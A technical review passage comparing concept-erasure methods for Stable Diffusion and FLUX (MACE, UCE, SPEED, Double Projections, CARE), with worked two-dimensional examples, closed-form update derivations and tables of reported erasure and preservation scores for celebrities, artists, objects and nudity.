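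*SELECT* repeated the experiment with the same anchor and obtained a harmonic mean of 87.30%, close to the original result. Later papers report higher scores. *Semantic Surgery* (2025), for example, reports about 96.5% for its zero-shot method on the same list of celebrities and cites Lu and colleagues' figure of 89.2% for MACE.

### Which part does the erasing

Stage one alone leaves two thirds of the images recognisable, as expected, because it deliberately keeps the name's own key and value in place. Chen and colleagues had much more success editing only the end token, but their prompts often implied nudity without naming it, whereas every prompt in the celebrity test contained the name.

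Recognition of the erased people falls to almost nothing once the LoRAs are included, so the LoRAs appear to do most of the erasing. The merging method determines how many other people the model can still generate. Replacing the weighted sum with the formula nearly doubled retention, from 32.16% to 61.78%, but made some of the erased people recognisable again. Late-step sampling improved both erasure and retention, raising retention by almost as much as the change of merging method did.

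The ablation includes no version that uses the LoRAs without stage one, so it does not show how much stage one contributes to the full method. It also does not show whether removing residual information, the reason for MACE's design, is necessary.

*TRACE* (2025), which is unrelated to TRCE, comes closest to the missing test. It is another hybrid. It first edits the target's own token with a formula, then trains a LoRA for each concept with a loss that constrains the denoising path. In its ablation, leaving out either the attention-layer edit or the denoising constraint made the erasure incomplete or lowered image quality. This is weak evidence about MACE, since *TRACE* is a single-author preprint and MACE's formula edits the neighbouring tokens instead of the target.

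A second experiment by Lu and colleagues complicates the picture. They trained LoRAs for only one of the two kinds of projection:

| LoRAs trained for | Gradient steps | Erased people recognised | Retained people recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 50 | 12.72% | 80.54% |
| Values only | 50 | 0.77% | 38.65% |
| Values only | 5 | 12.72% | 80.45% |
| Values only | 1 | 15.39% | 82.37% |
| Both | 50 | 4.31% | 84.56% |

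Recognition fell from 67.79% to 15.39% with a single gradient step on the value projections, but so little training seems unlikely to account for the whole fall. The runs may have used different preservation weights. Lu and colleagues note that stage one erases less when its settings favour preservation, so stage one alone may be able to bring recognition below 67.79%.

The loss probably explains the damage from 50 steps on the values. A layer's attention map depends on its keys and queries, not on its values. Changing the values can therefore lower attention only by altering the image features passed to later layers, and that may affect every face.

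### Objects, styles and nudity

Lu and colleagues erased each of the ten object classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images, from a separate fresh copy of SD 1.4. MACE had the best average harmonic mean across these classes of the methods they tested.

| Method | Target recognised | Synonyms recognised | Other classes recognised | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98.63% | 83.64% | 98.63% | – |
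| UCE | 13.54% | 23.18% | 98.45% | 85.48% |
| ESD-u | 18.27% | 16.26% | 86.76% | 83.69% |
| MACE | 8.49% | 10.53% | 97.35% | 92.61% |

MACE's clearest advantage is on synonyms, although it received no list of them. Airplanes and trucks account for nearly three quarters of its lead over UCE. For birds, cats and deer, the two methods differ by at most about a quarter of a point.

Lu and colleagues also set MACE's preservation weight separately for each class, from 0.1 for trucks to 1,000 for airplanes, but ran the other methods with their recommended settings. Some of MACE's lead may therefore come from tuning. The anchors probably matter less here, since Lu and colleagues picked them at random from generic scenes, such as "ground" for an airplane and "forest" for a cat.

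When MACE erased 100 artists, with "art" as the anchor, the CLIP score fell from 29.63 to 22.59 on prompts naming those artists, but only from 28.90 to 28.58 on prompts naming retained artists. The difference between the two final scores, 5.99, was the largest of any method in the comparison.

To remove nudity, Lu and colleagues erased "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual" together, with "a person wearing clothes" as the anchor and 120 training steps instead of 50. On the 4,703 I2P prompts, NudeNet detections fell from 743 to 111, compared with 123 for ESD-u and 182 for UCE. More than a third of the remaining detections were feet. Detections of female breasts, genitals and buttocks fell from 320 to 27, compared with 34 for ESD-u and 51 for UCE. Detections of male genitals stayed at seven.

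After this edit, images matched ordinary prompts less closely. The CLIP score on COCO captions dropped from 31.34 to 29.41, the lowest in the comparison, although the FID against real photographs improved slightly. When Chen and colleagues tested MACE against the unedited model's own images, its FID was 17.44, the worst of the methods they compared, while UCE's was 13.64. Erasing all seven I2P themes, which include violence and self-harm, raised MACE's FID to 56.33 and cut its CLIP score from 30.97 to 21.66. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have found the best settings for MACE, but a fall of that size means many pictures no longer match their prompts.

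### From ten concepts to a hundred

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that MACE's harmonic mean declines noticeably as the number of erased celebrities grows from 10 to 100, and that this could prevent it from erasing thousands. Merging the LoRAs by formula reduces the interference between them but does not eliminate it, because they must all still fit into the same 32 matrices.

Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, report that as more celebrities are erased, Stable Diffusion becomes worse at drawing "person", the general category to which they all belong. This is another problem for MACE, which uses "a person" as the anchor and relies on the model to draw one.

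Tu and colleagues' remedy keeps MACE's attention loss but trains one LoRA for a group of related concepts, such as several species of bird. It fixes the matrix $D$ before training, with rows perpendicular to the directions that represent the general category. For an embedding $c$ in those directions, $Dc$ is zero, so the LoRA has no effect on it, whatever values training gives $B$. Tu and colleagues also object that training one LoRA per concept makes storage grow with the number of concepts. In MACE, storage grows this way only during the edit, because the final merge discards the separate LoRAs.

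## How many concepts one edit can hold

MACE merges its LoRAs by solving for all of them together, but its scores decline as the number of erased celebrities grows from 10 to 100. UCE has no trained parts, so it shows more directly how many concepts a least-squares solution can hold. Its formula accepts a list of any length, but the reported results conflict. Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists with little harm to ordinary prompts, while two other groups ran UCE on 100 concepts and got a model that barely followed its prompts.

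### Two sums and one inverse

With the regulariser included, UCE's solution is $W = BA^{-1}$, where

$$A = G_E + G_P + \lambda I, \qquad B = W^{\text{old}} (G_P + \lambda I) + \sum_{c_i \in E} v_i^* c_i^\top$$

As before, $G_E$ and $G_P$ are the sums of the outer products $c\,c^\top$ over the targets and over the preserved concepts. Each concept adds one outer product to $A$ and one to $B$. In SD 1.4, $A$ is a $768 \times 768$ matrix regardless of how many embeddings the lists contain. $A$ depends only on the text embeddings, so all 32 projections can use the same inverse. Li and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds for erasing 10 celebrities with UCE and 2.1 seconds for erasing 100. MACE, which trains a LoRA for each person, took 207 and 1,736 seconds.

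The order of the concepts does not matter, because $A$ and $B$ are sums. An engineer who keeps both can add a 101st artist later and get exactly the matrix that a joint edit of all 101 would have given. Subtracting an artist's term from each sum and solving again undoes that artist's erasure.

Editing in sequence is different. Here the engineer applies one edit, discards the sums, and applies the next edit to the changed matrix. Take two dimensions again, with the identity as the original matrix, and redirect $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ with the smallest possible change. Then redirect a second concept, $(0.6, 0.8)$, to $(1, 0)$ in the same way. The two steps give

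$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and then}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0.16 & -0.12 \end{pmatrix}$$

The final matrix handles the second concept correctly, but the first now produces $(0.6, 0.16)$ instead of $(0, 1)$. The second edit has restored 60% of the component that the first one removed. Solving for both together gives a matrix that meets both demands exactly:

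$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.25 \\ 1 & -0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

ROME's collapse after ten thousand successive edits is the clearest evidence of this problem in closed-form editing, and fine-tuning has a similar problem. Gandikota and colleagues found that ESD damaged the model more when they trained on one artist after another, so for their comparison they drew artists at random during a single run of 1,000 steps. Lu and colleagues blame the failure of sequential training on catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites the results of earlier training. They argue that training on all concepts in parallel avoids this but causes the concepts to interfere with one another. Concepts also interfere in a joint closed-form solution, because they all share one matrix.

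### Three demands in two dimensions

The earlier example with an anchor in the preserve set shows how this interference arises. The target $c = (1, 0)$ should produce $(0, 1)$, while the neighbour $p = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the anchor $a = (0, 1)$ should stay as they are. Without a regulariser, UCE gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 1.48 & 1.64 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 1.64 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.18 & 0.24 \\ 0.82 & 0.76 \end{pmatrix}$$

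and misses all three demands. They are incompatible because the neighbour is a weighted sum of the other two vectors, $p = 0.6c + 0.8a$. Any matrix that sends both $c$ and $a$ to $(0, 1)$ must send $p$ to $(0, 1.4)$, but the preserve set asks for $(0.6, 0.8)$. The discrepancy is $(0.6, -0.6)$, and least squares divides it among the three concepts:

| Concept | Wanted | Obtained | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
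| Target | (0, 1) | (0.18, 0.82) | (0.18, −0.18) |
| Neighbour | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.30, 1.10) | (−0.30, 0.30) |
| Anchor | (0, 1) | (0.24, 0.76) | (0.24, −0.24) |

The errors are in the proportions 0.6, −1 and 0.8, which are the coefficients of the relation between the three vectors. The neighbour has the largest coefficient in absolute value, so it has the largest error, even though the edit was supposed to protect it.

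Preserved concepts never conflict, because the original matrix already produces the required output for each of them. A conflict can arise only if a target's embedding is a weighted sum of other embeddings on the target and preserve lists. A long preserve list makes this likely. Once the preserved embeddings span all 768 dimensions, every target embedding is such a sum, and only the original matrix preserves everything exactly.

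### What the two bounds prove

Two theoretical results describe the damage to preserved concepts. The theorem by Zhang and colleagues, which gave the 37% figure for the neighbour in this example, covers an edit with one target. A preserved vector $p$ must move if it overlaps the target, but this overlap is measured by $c^\top A^{-1}p$, which depends on everything else on the lists. The anchor in the example has a dot product of zero with the target, yet it moves 29% as far as the target does. It moves in the opposite direction because $c^\top A^{-1}a$ is negative, a case the theorem's condition excludes.

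Li and colleagues prove a bound for any number of targets. Put the targets, anchors and preserved embeddings in the columns of $C_1$, $C_*$ and $C_0$. With all the preference weights in the objective set to one, their result is

$$\|\Delta W\, C_0\|^2 \;\geq\; \frac{\sigma_{\min}^2\,\sigma_r^2\,\kappa^2}{\|A\|^2}\,\|C_0\|^2 > 0$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the original matrix, $\sigma_r$ is the smallest nonzero singular value of $(C_* - C_1)C_1^\top$, and $\kappa$ measures how far the columns of $A^{-1}C_0$ extend into the directions of the targets. The proof assumes that $\kappa$ is positive. If every preserved embedding is perpendicular to every target, $\kappa$ is zero and the preserved outputs do not change. The bound therefore requires some overlap between preserved and target embeddings, which real names almost certainly have.

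Even then, the bound guarantees only that the error is not zero. Longer lists make $\|A\|$ larger, which tends to weaken the bound. Li and colleagues argue that preservation errors accumulate as the number of targets grows, but the inequality does not show this, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

### One thousand artists

Gandikota and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on this question. In each edit, they erased some of 1,000 listed artists and preserved the rest. They then tested each edited model on 30,000 COCO captions, measuring FID against real photographs.

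| Artists erased | Artists preserved | CLIP score | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 31.32 | 14.49 | – |
| 1 | 999 | 31.35 | 14.37 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 995 | 31.25 | 14.30 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 15.56 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 15.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

With up to 50 artists erased, the pictures match their captions as well as before. At 100, the CLIP score is more than a point lower, although the FID barely worsens. The LPIPS distance of 0.30 is also larger than the 0.23 that ESD-u caused when it removed nudity, so the edited model draws noticeably different pictures, though most still fit the caption. By 500, its pictures often don't match the caption. The table has no row between 100 and 500, but sample images in the styles of artists on neither list had begun to change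 after 300 erasures.

Gandikota and colleagues conclude that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities, and that erasing too many damages the visual knowledge it gained in training. But the edit does not change the layers that draw the image, so a simpler explanation is that the new key and value projections no longer give those layers usable information about ordinary words.

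The results also show that going past 768 artists does not cause a sudden failure. Every row has 1,000 artists on its lists, more than can be linearly independent in 768 dimensions, yet the edits in the first few rows do almost no harm. $A$ is the same in all seven edits because it sums the outer products for all 1,000 names, regardless of which list they are on. Moving an artist from the preserve set to the targets changes only $B$. The total change is therefore a sum over the erased artists, and a given artist's contribution, $(v_i^* - W^{\text{old}}c_i)\, c_i^\top A^{-1}$, is the same whether the edit erases ten artists or 500. If these contributions point in similar directions, their effects on other words add up.

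They probably do, since all the artists have the same anchor. Suppose each embedding is the sum of a part $s$ common to all names and a part of its own, and that the individual parts all have length $r$ and are perpendicular to one another and to $s$. With $n$ targets and $m$ preserved concepts, the output for $s$ then moves by

$$\frac{n\,\|s\|^2}{(n+m)\,\|s\|^2 + r^2 + \lambda}$$

times the average change that the edit requests for its targets. When the lists are long, this fraction is close to $n/(n+m)$, the share of listed concepts that are targets. It is about 10% for 100 artists out of 1,000, and 50% for 500. If an ordinary word such as "table" also contains some of $s$, its output moves too. Real embeddings are less tidy, but the model explains how damage can depend on the balance between the two lists rather than on their combined length.

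A perfect fit to the targets can be harmful as well. In two dimensions, redirecting both $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0, 1)$ gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The erasure error is zero, but every input now produces a multiple of the anchor. A matrix that sends 500 linearly independent names exactly to "art" has to map the differences between them to zero, and these differences span 499 of the 768 dimensions. Other words lose whatever meaning they carry in those dimensions. The preserve set counteracts this loss, but it has shrunk to half its original size at 500 erasures and is empty at 1,000.

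The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of more targets from the effect of a smaller preserve set, because one grows exactly as the other shrinks. With 500 artists preserved, the smaller preserve set is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since preserving 500 was enough to leave unlisted artists almost unaffected when Gandikota and colleagues erased only ten.

### A hundred artists and a hundred celebrities

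Lu and colleagues used UCE to remove 100 artists they chose themselves and found far more damage. The CLIP score on 30,000 COCO captions fell from 31.34 to 19.17, and the FID rose from 14.04 to 77.72. These values are closer to the row for 500 artists in the table above than to the row for 100.

UCE did erase the artists. On prompts that named them, the CLIP score fell from 29.63 to 21.31. On prompts that named the 100 artists to be retained, it fell only from 28.90 to 25.70, a loss of about three points, compared with twelve on the COCO captions, which describe everyday scenes. One would expect this difference if the preserve set contained artists' names but no ordinary words.

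Li and colleagues tested UCE on celebrities, with "person" as the anchor and 100 other celebrities to keep in every run. They identified the faces with the GIPHY detector.

| Celebrities erased | Erased people recognised | Retained people recognised | CLIP score on COCO | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 90.18% | 89.66% | 26.53 | – |
| 10 | 0.20% | 71.19% | 24.07 | 83.81 |
| 50 | 0.00% | 31.94% | 13.45 | 209.93 |
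| 100 | 0.00% | 20.92% | 13.49 | 185.46 |

(The first figure for the unedited model refers to the 100 people in the largest edit.)

A model that can no longer draw a recognisable person would also score 0%, and with the COCO score cut in half, general failure probably accounts for much of this result. In the same test, MACE left 4.80% of the erased people and 80.20% of the others recognisable, with a CLIP score of 24.80. In their own earlier celebrity tests, Lu and colleagues also found that UCE's specificity fell rapidly once they erased more than ten people.

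These edits listed only 200 people, far fewer than 768. If their embeddings are linearly independent, some matrix satisfies all 200 demands exactly. Such a solution can require very large weights, though. For one target and one preserved concept separated by an angle $\theta$, the smallest change that redirects the target and leaves the other alone has size

$$\|\Delta W\|_F = \frac{\|v^* - W^{\text{old}}c\|}{\|c\|\,\sin\theta}$$

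$1/\sin\theta$ is 1.25 at a cosine similarity of 0.6 and about 7 at 0.99. A change that large can strongly affect words on neither list, but a regulariser that prevents it keeps the edit from fully meeting the requirements for the listed words. The similarity between embeddings therefore matters well before their number reaches 768.

### Why the results for 100 concepts differ

The gap between the two artist experiments most likely comes from the size of the preserve set. Gandikota and colleagues preserved 900 artists. Lu and colleagues do not state how many UCE preserved in their artist test, but they had a retention group of 100 and say that UCE was "preserving only 100" in their celebrity test. If UCE also preserved 100 artists, half the listed concepts were targets, as in the run with 500 erased and 500 preserved. That would explain why the two runs scored similarly, because the part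 the names have in common would move about halfway to the anchor in both.

The celebrity results fit this explanation only roughly. Ten targets among 110 people make up 9% of the lists, about the same share as 100 artists among 1,000, yet the CLIP score fell by 2.5 points instead of 1.2. When Gandikota and colleagues erased all ten Imagenette classes with no preserve set, the score fell by only 0.3 points, which fits the explanation only if the requested changes partly cancel. Different anchors for the ten objects could cause this, but they do not report which anchors they used.

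The kind of concept may matter too. COCO captions often describe people, so redirecting 100 celebrities to "person" might disturb words such as "man" and "woman" more than redirecting painters to "art" would. The choice of names could also matter. Lu and colleagues erased artists whose names run alphabetically from Brent Heighton to Clemens Ascher, including 13 whose first name is Charles. The last token of each name reflects the tokens before it, so the embeddings of these names may overlap more than those of randomly chosen artists.

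Differences in how the papers compute FID explain only part of the disagreement. Gandikota and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both compare 30,000 images with real photographs, and their unedited models score almost the same, so the gap between 15.09 and 77.72 is real. Li and colleagues compare the edited model with the unedited one on 1,000 captions, and FID tends to be higher with fewer images. In their setup, erasing only Snoopy with UCE gave an FID of 22.18, while Gandikota and colleagues reported 1.82 for their nudity edit, also measured against the unedited model's images. The 185.46 for 100 celebrities is therefore not comparable with the 77.72 for 100 artists. CLIP scores started from different levels in the two papers, but each fell by 12 or 13 points, so both models were badly damaged.

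Erasing the same 100 artists twice, once while preserving 100 others and once while preserving 900, would show how much the size of the preserve set matters. Until someone runs that test, the figure of 100 artists is best read as applying to edits that preserve nine names for each one erased. Preserving ordinary words would also help, since results for everyday captions worsened most in the artist test by Lu and colleagues. MACE does this by including embeddings from COCO captions. Null-space methods go further by forbidding changes to the preserved outputs. EMCID edits the text encoder instead and is designed for up to 1,000 concepts.

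## Protecting other concepts with null-space constraints

UCE minimizes the combined error on the preserve set and the targets, so its solution includes some damage to preserved concepts whenever that lowers the total. Null-space methods instead allow only weight changes that leave the output for every preserved concept unchanged, and use the one that best redirects the target.

If the columns of $C_0$ are the preserved embeddings, the weight change $\Delta W$ must satisfy $\Delta W\, C_0 = 0$. This means that every row of $\Delta W$ must be perpendicular to every preserved embedding. The directions perpendicular to all of these embeddings make up the null space.

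Li and colleagues trace this constraint to 2021 research on continual learning, which used it to stop new training from overwriting what a model had learned from earlier tasks. Fang and colleagues applied it to language models in 2024 with AlphaEdit, which edits the MLP layers. SPEED and Double Projections apply it to image generators.

### From a preserve set to a projector

The null space comes from a singular value decomposition:

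$$C_0 C_0^\top = U \Lambda U^\top$$

In SD 1.4, the columns of $U$ are 768 perpendicular directions of length one. The matrix $\Lambda$ has one singular value for each, which measures how strongly the preserved embeddings extend in that direction. A value of zero means that none of them does. With the zero-value directions as the columns of $\hat U$, the matrix

$$P = \hat U \hat U^\top$$

removes from any vector the part that a weighted sum of preserved embeddings could reproduce. $Pc_0$ is therefore zero for every preserved embedding $c_0$, and any weight change that ends in a multiplication by $P$ meets the condition.

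For a single target $c$ with anchor $c^*$, Zhang and colleagues derive the update as follows. The target's output has to shift by $b = W^{\text{old}}(c^* - c)$. Every permitted change has the form $\Delta W = Z \hat U^\top$ for some matrix $Z$, and it shifts the target's output by $Zx$, where $x = \hat U^\top c$. The smallest $Z$ that gives $Zx = b$ is $b\,x^\top / \|x\|^2$. Substituting it, and using $\hat U x = Pc$, gives

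$$\Delta W = \frac{b\,(Pc)^\top}{c^\top P c}$$

Multiplying this matrix by $c$ gives $b$, so the target's new output equals the anchor's old output. Multiplying it by a preserved embedding gives zero. ROME's update has the same form, with $C^{-1}k_*$ in place of $Pc$.

Take the earlier example again, with the identity as the original matrix, the target $(1, 0)$, the anchor $(0, 1)$ and the neighbour $(0.6, 0.8)$ in the preserve set. The null space is the line through $(0.8, -0.6)$, so $Pc = (0.64, -0.48)$ and

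$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 1 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

Without its regulariser, UCE gave the same matrix as the null-space method. More generally, for one target that is not a weighted sum of preserved embeddings, UCE's update approaches the null-space update as its regulariser shrinks to zero. The two methods differ when UCE keeps its regulariser or when the editing and preservation requirements conflict.

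Adding the anchor to the preserve set creates such a conflict. The neighbour and the anchor together span the plane, so $P$ is zero and the formula divides by zero. UCE spread the error over all three concepts, but the null-space method permits no edit.

### A preserve set that fills the space

Each linearly independent embedding in the preserve set removes one dimension from the null space, so $768 - \mathrm{rank}(C_0)$ dimensions remain. Realistic preserve sets can use up all of them. Li and colleagues collected 1,352 fictional characters from Wikipedia, all with at least 500,000 page views over four years, and took 1,734 artists from UCE.

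Preserving more concepts can cause problems even before the null space disappears. The size of the update is $\|b\| / \|Pc\|$, and adding an embedding to the preserve set can shorten $Pc$ but never lengthen it. Protecting many concepts close to the target therefore requires a large change to the weights, which may disturb concepts in neither the erase set nor the preserve set.

AlphaEdit treats small singular values as zero, and SPEED does the same. SPEED's cutoff is $10^{-1}$ when it erases one or a few concepts and $10^{-4}$ for large groups of celebrities. This gives the edit more permitted directions, but the outputs for preserved concepts can now move. Zhang and colleagues prove that each of these outputs moves by at most $\|Z\|\,\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the largest singular value of $C_0$ treated as zero. A higher cutoff raises $\sigma$ but lowers $\|Z\|$, because more of the target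 then lies in the permitted directions.

Li and colleagues show how much this approximation can weaken the protection of other concepts. They erased Van Gogh with the plain constraint and measured the FID between images of four other painters before and after the edit. It averaged 50.43, compared with 44.46 for UCE. UCE also erased less, lowering the CLIP score for Van Gogh from 28.75 to only 28.10, while the null-space edit lowered it to 27.20. Even so, the constraint gave the other painters no clear protection once the list was long.

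### How SPEED refines the preserve set

SPEED first shortens the preserve set by computing a trial edit that ignores it, using TIME's formula with $\lambda = 1$, and measuring how far this edit would move each preserved concept's output. It keeps only the concepts whose outputs would move more than average. With one target, the squared movement is proportional to $(c^\top c_0)^2$, so the filter keeps the concepts whose embeddings overlap most with the target's.

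Filtering this way saves dimensions for the concepts most at risk, but it relies on a trial edit that differs from the final edit. In the two-dimensional example, the trial edit leaves the anchor $(0, 1)$ unchanged, so the filter would drop it from the preserve set. The null-space edit would then move it to $(0.75, 0.25)$. Such shifts should be smaller in 768 dimensions, where the constraint usually changes the update less.

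Next, SPEED adds variations of the remaining concepts. It adds noise only along the direction to which the matrix $W$ responds least, so the variations give nearly the same output as the original. Noise in random directions would produce meaningless embeddings, each using up another dimension. SPEED makes ten variations for each concept and filters them in the same way. They all vary along a single direction, so they add at most one dimension to the preserve set. They also raise the singular values of $C_0C_0^\top$, which leaves fewer directions below the cutoff and may account for part of the benefit.

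Finally, SPEED fixes the outputs for the start token and the empty prompt, because both play a part in every image. With these embeddings in the columns of $C_2$ and the targets and anchors in $C_1$ and $C_*$, it solves

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \|(W + \Delta P)\,C_1 - W C_*\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta P\, C_2 = 0$$

The separate condition is useful because $P$ is approximate. Embeddings that are only in the preserve set may move slightly, but those in $C_2$ may not move at all. The problem still has a closed-form solution:

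$$\Delta P = W(C_* - C_1)\,C_1^\top P\,Q\,M, \qquad M = (C_1C_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

$$Q = I - M C_2\,(C_2^\top P M C_2)^{-1} C_2^\top P$$

Without $Q$, this is the ordinary regularised edit inside the null space. $Q$ removes whatever would affect the columns of $C_2$.

Li and colleagues add these parts one at a time in an ablation of the Van Gogh edit. Lower is better in every column, and both FID values compare the edited model with the unedited one.

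| Version | CLIP score, Van Gogh | FID, four other painters | FID, COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space constraint only | 27.20 | 50.43 | 26.33 |
| Start token and empty prompt fixed | 27.20 | 48.17 | 24.95 |
| Preserve set filtered as well | 26.68 | 38.02 | 20.57 |
| Random variations added | 26.30 | 32.62 | 20.99 |
| Directed variations instead | 26.29 | 29.35 | 20.36 |

Filtering helps most, and it improves erasure and preservation together. Both gains are what one would expect from a larger null space.

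UCE sometimes protects neighbouring concepts better than SPEED. After the removal of Picasso, Monet's FID was 19.87 with SPEED and 16.72 with UCE, and SPEED also preserved Picasso slightly less well when Monet was removed. UCE again erased less in both cases. SPEED's advantage is clearer with more targets. When Li and colleagues went from erasing Snoopy alone to erasing Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob, Pikachu's FID rose from 16.81 to 21.40 with SPEED and from 19.06 to 29.20 with UCE. Thirty people recruited online judged SPEED's erasure of the three characters successful in 98.47% of their votes.

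### One hundred celebrities in five seconds

The celebrity test, in which UCE reduced the model to near uselessness, compares SPEED with MACE as follows:

| Celebrities erased | Method | Time in seconds | Erased people recognised | Retained people recognised | CLIP score on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | MACE | 207 | 1.62% | 87.73% | 26.36 |
| 10 | SPEED | 3.8 | 1.81% | 89.09% | 26.47 |
| 50 | MACE | 936 | 3.41% | 84.31% | 25.45 |
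| 50 | SPEED | 4.2 | 3.46% | 88.48% | 26.46 |
| 100 | MACE | 1,736 | 4.80% | 80.20% | 24.80 |
| 100 | SPEED | 5.0 | 5.87% | 85.54% | 26.22 |

When erasing 100 celebrities, MACE removes slightly more of the targets, but SPEED preserves more of the other concepts and has the higher harmonic mean (89.63% against 87.06%). SPEED is also about 350 times faster and needs no training. A closed-form edit can therefore handle 100 people, and UCE's failure on this task came from how it solved for the weights.

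The 85.54% covers only the 100 people on SPEED's preserve list, so it does not measure the effect on anyone else. It is also four points below the unedited model's 89.66%, even though an exact null space was available. A hundred names occupy at most 100 of the 768 dimensions. The filter may account for some of the loss, because it drops the names that the trial edit would move least.

The null-space constraint is probably not the only reason SPEED preserved performance on ordinary prompts. The list contained no everyday words, yet the CLIP score on COCO captions stayed at 26.22, compared with 13.49 for UCE. SPEED also holds the empty prompt fixed and changes only the value projections. The celebrity experiment does not separate the effects of these choices from the effect of the constraint.

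### Double Projections against UCE

Zhang and colleagues gave UCE and Double Projections the same anchors, so they treat the comparison as a test of the null-space constraint. The table shows averages over ten objects or five painters, erased one at a time. "Loss" is the drop in accuracy on the other classes, in percentage points.

| Task | UCE: target recognised | UCE: loss | Double Projections: target recognised | Double Projections: loss |
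|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, SD 1.4 | 7.8% | 6.7 | 0.8% | 2.4 |
| Painters, SD 1.4 | 14.5% | 1.1 | 11.7% | 0.5 |
| Objects, FLUX | 23.9% | 2.2 | 1.0% | 0.6 |

Most of the gap in erasure on SD 1.4 comes from "golf ball" and "cassette player", for which UCE edited only the last token. Without those two classes, the averages are 1.25% for UCE and 0.75% for Double Projections. Over the same eight classes, UCE still loses 5.0 points in preservation, while Double Projections loses 1.9. When Zhang and colleagues let UCE edit every token of a name, its loss for what appears to be the cassette player fell from 20.8 to 16.2 points, compared with 3.3 for Double Projections. The constraint seems to protect other concepts, but how much it helps with erasure is less clear.

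On FLUX, they edited the embedding layers, where words enter the model, and left the attention layers unchanged. UCE left a church in 63% of images and a golf ball in 76%, while Double Projections left them in 12% and 1%. Double Projections also kept images of the other classes closer to the originals, with an average LPIPS distance of 0.058, compared with 0.118 for UCE. The tench was an exception, at 0.135 for Double Projections and 0.112 for UCE.

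A further test on FLUX used seven classes outside the usual ten, such as airliners and coffee mugs. Removing "cassette player" lowered average accuracy on these classes by 0.43 points with Double Projections and by 4.43 with UCE. Zhang and colleagues present this as generalisation beyond the preserve set, but they also say that the set included the loudspeaker, a near neighbour of the target, so it is uncertain how many of the seven classes were unlisted.

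### CARE: removing only what the target does not share

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) applies a related idea to the attention values. Its method, CARE, changes each attention value during image generation, after the value projection has produced it, and edits no weights.

CARE builds on AdaVD, which records the target's attention value $t$ and subtracts from every value $v$ its component along $t$. A gate $\delta$ applies the subtraction only where $v$ points in nearly the same direction as $t$. However, $t$ also contains features needed to generate other concepts. The value for Bruce Lee, for instance, presumably includes much of what all faces have in common.

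CARE therefore records the values of a few concepts to keep, six by default, as the rows of a matrix $B$. It replaces $t$ with a direction $d$ that gives less weight to whatever these $M$ concepts share with the target:

$$d = \Big(\tfrac{1}{M} B^\top B + \gamma I\Big)^{-1} t, \qquad v' = v - \delta\,\frac{d^\top v}{d^\top d}\, d$$

When $\gamma$ is very large, $d$ points along $t$ and CARE becomes AdaVD. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, $d$ becomes perpendicular to all the kept values, so the subtraction no longer affects them.

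Suppose the target's value is $(1, 0)$, the one kept value is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the gate is fully open. AdaVD reduces the kept value to $(0, 0.8)$. The strict version of CARE leaves the kept value unchanged and reduces the target to $(0.36, 0.48)$, which is 0.6 times the kept value. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the kept value moves slightly, to about $(0.49, 0.86)$. Upman and colleagues prove exact preservation for the strict version but test the softer one, so the proof does not cover their results.

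Their ablation varies $\gamma$ when erasing two celebrities, Bruce Lee and Melania Trump. The CLIP score is for the erased person, and the FID is for one other person (Tom Cruise for Lee, Anne Hathaway for Trump).

| $\gamma$ | Bruce Lee, CLIP score | Melania Trump, CLIP score | Tom Cruise, FID | Anne Hathaway, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 29.99 | 29.46 | 4.09 | 4.21 |
| 0.10 | 30.01 | 29.39 | 4.42 | 4.35 |
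| 0.20 | 17.19 | 21.59 | 6.53 | 5.09 |
| 1.00 | 17.65 | 20.99 | 10.06 | 5.33 |
| AdaVD | 18.95 | 22.33 | 11.72 | 6.93 |

The unedited scores for the two targets are 30.77 and 29.80, so at 0.10 the method erases almost nothing. At 0.20 it erases more than AdaVD and disturbs the other person less. Protecting concepts too close to the target also protects the target, as does a preserve set that fills the space. When Upman and colleagues replaced their default preserve set for Bruce Lee with closely related people, his CLIP score rose from 17.19 to 22.88.

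These runs are better evidence than the paper's main tables, which compare new CARE results with figures copied from the AdaVD paper. In the main tables, CARE usually has the lower FID for other concepts, but two of its SpongeBob scores are hard to reconcile. After Snoopy is removed, SpongeBob's FID is only 7.42, yet his CLIP score falls from 27.30 to 22.74. Images so close to the originals should match their prompts about as well. CARE also erases some targets less effectively than AdaVD when several are removed together. With Snoopy and Mickey both removed, Mickey's CLIP score is 22.55 for CARE and 19.93 for AdaVD.

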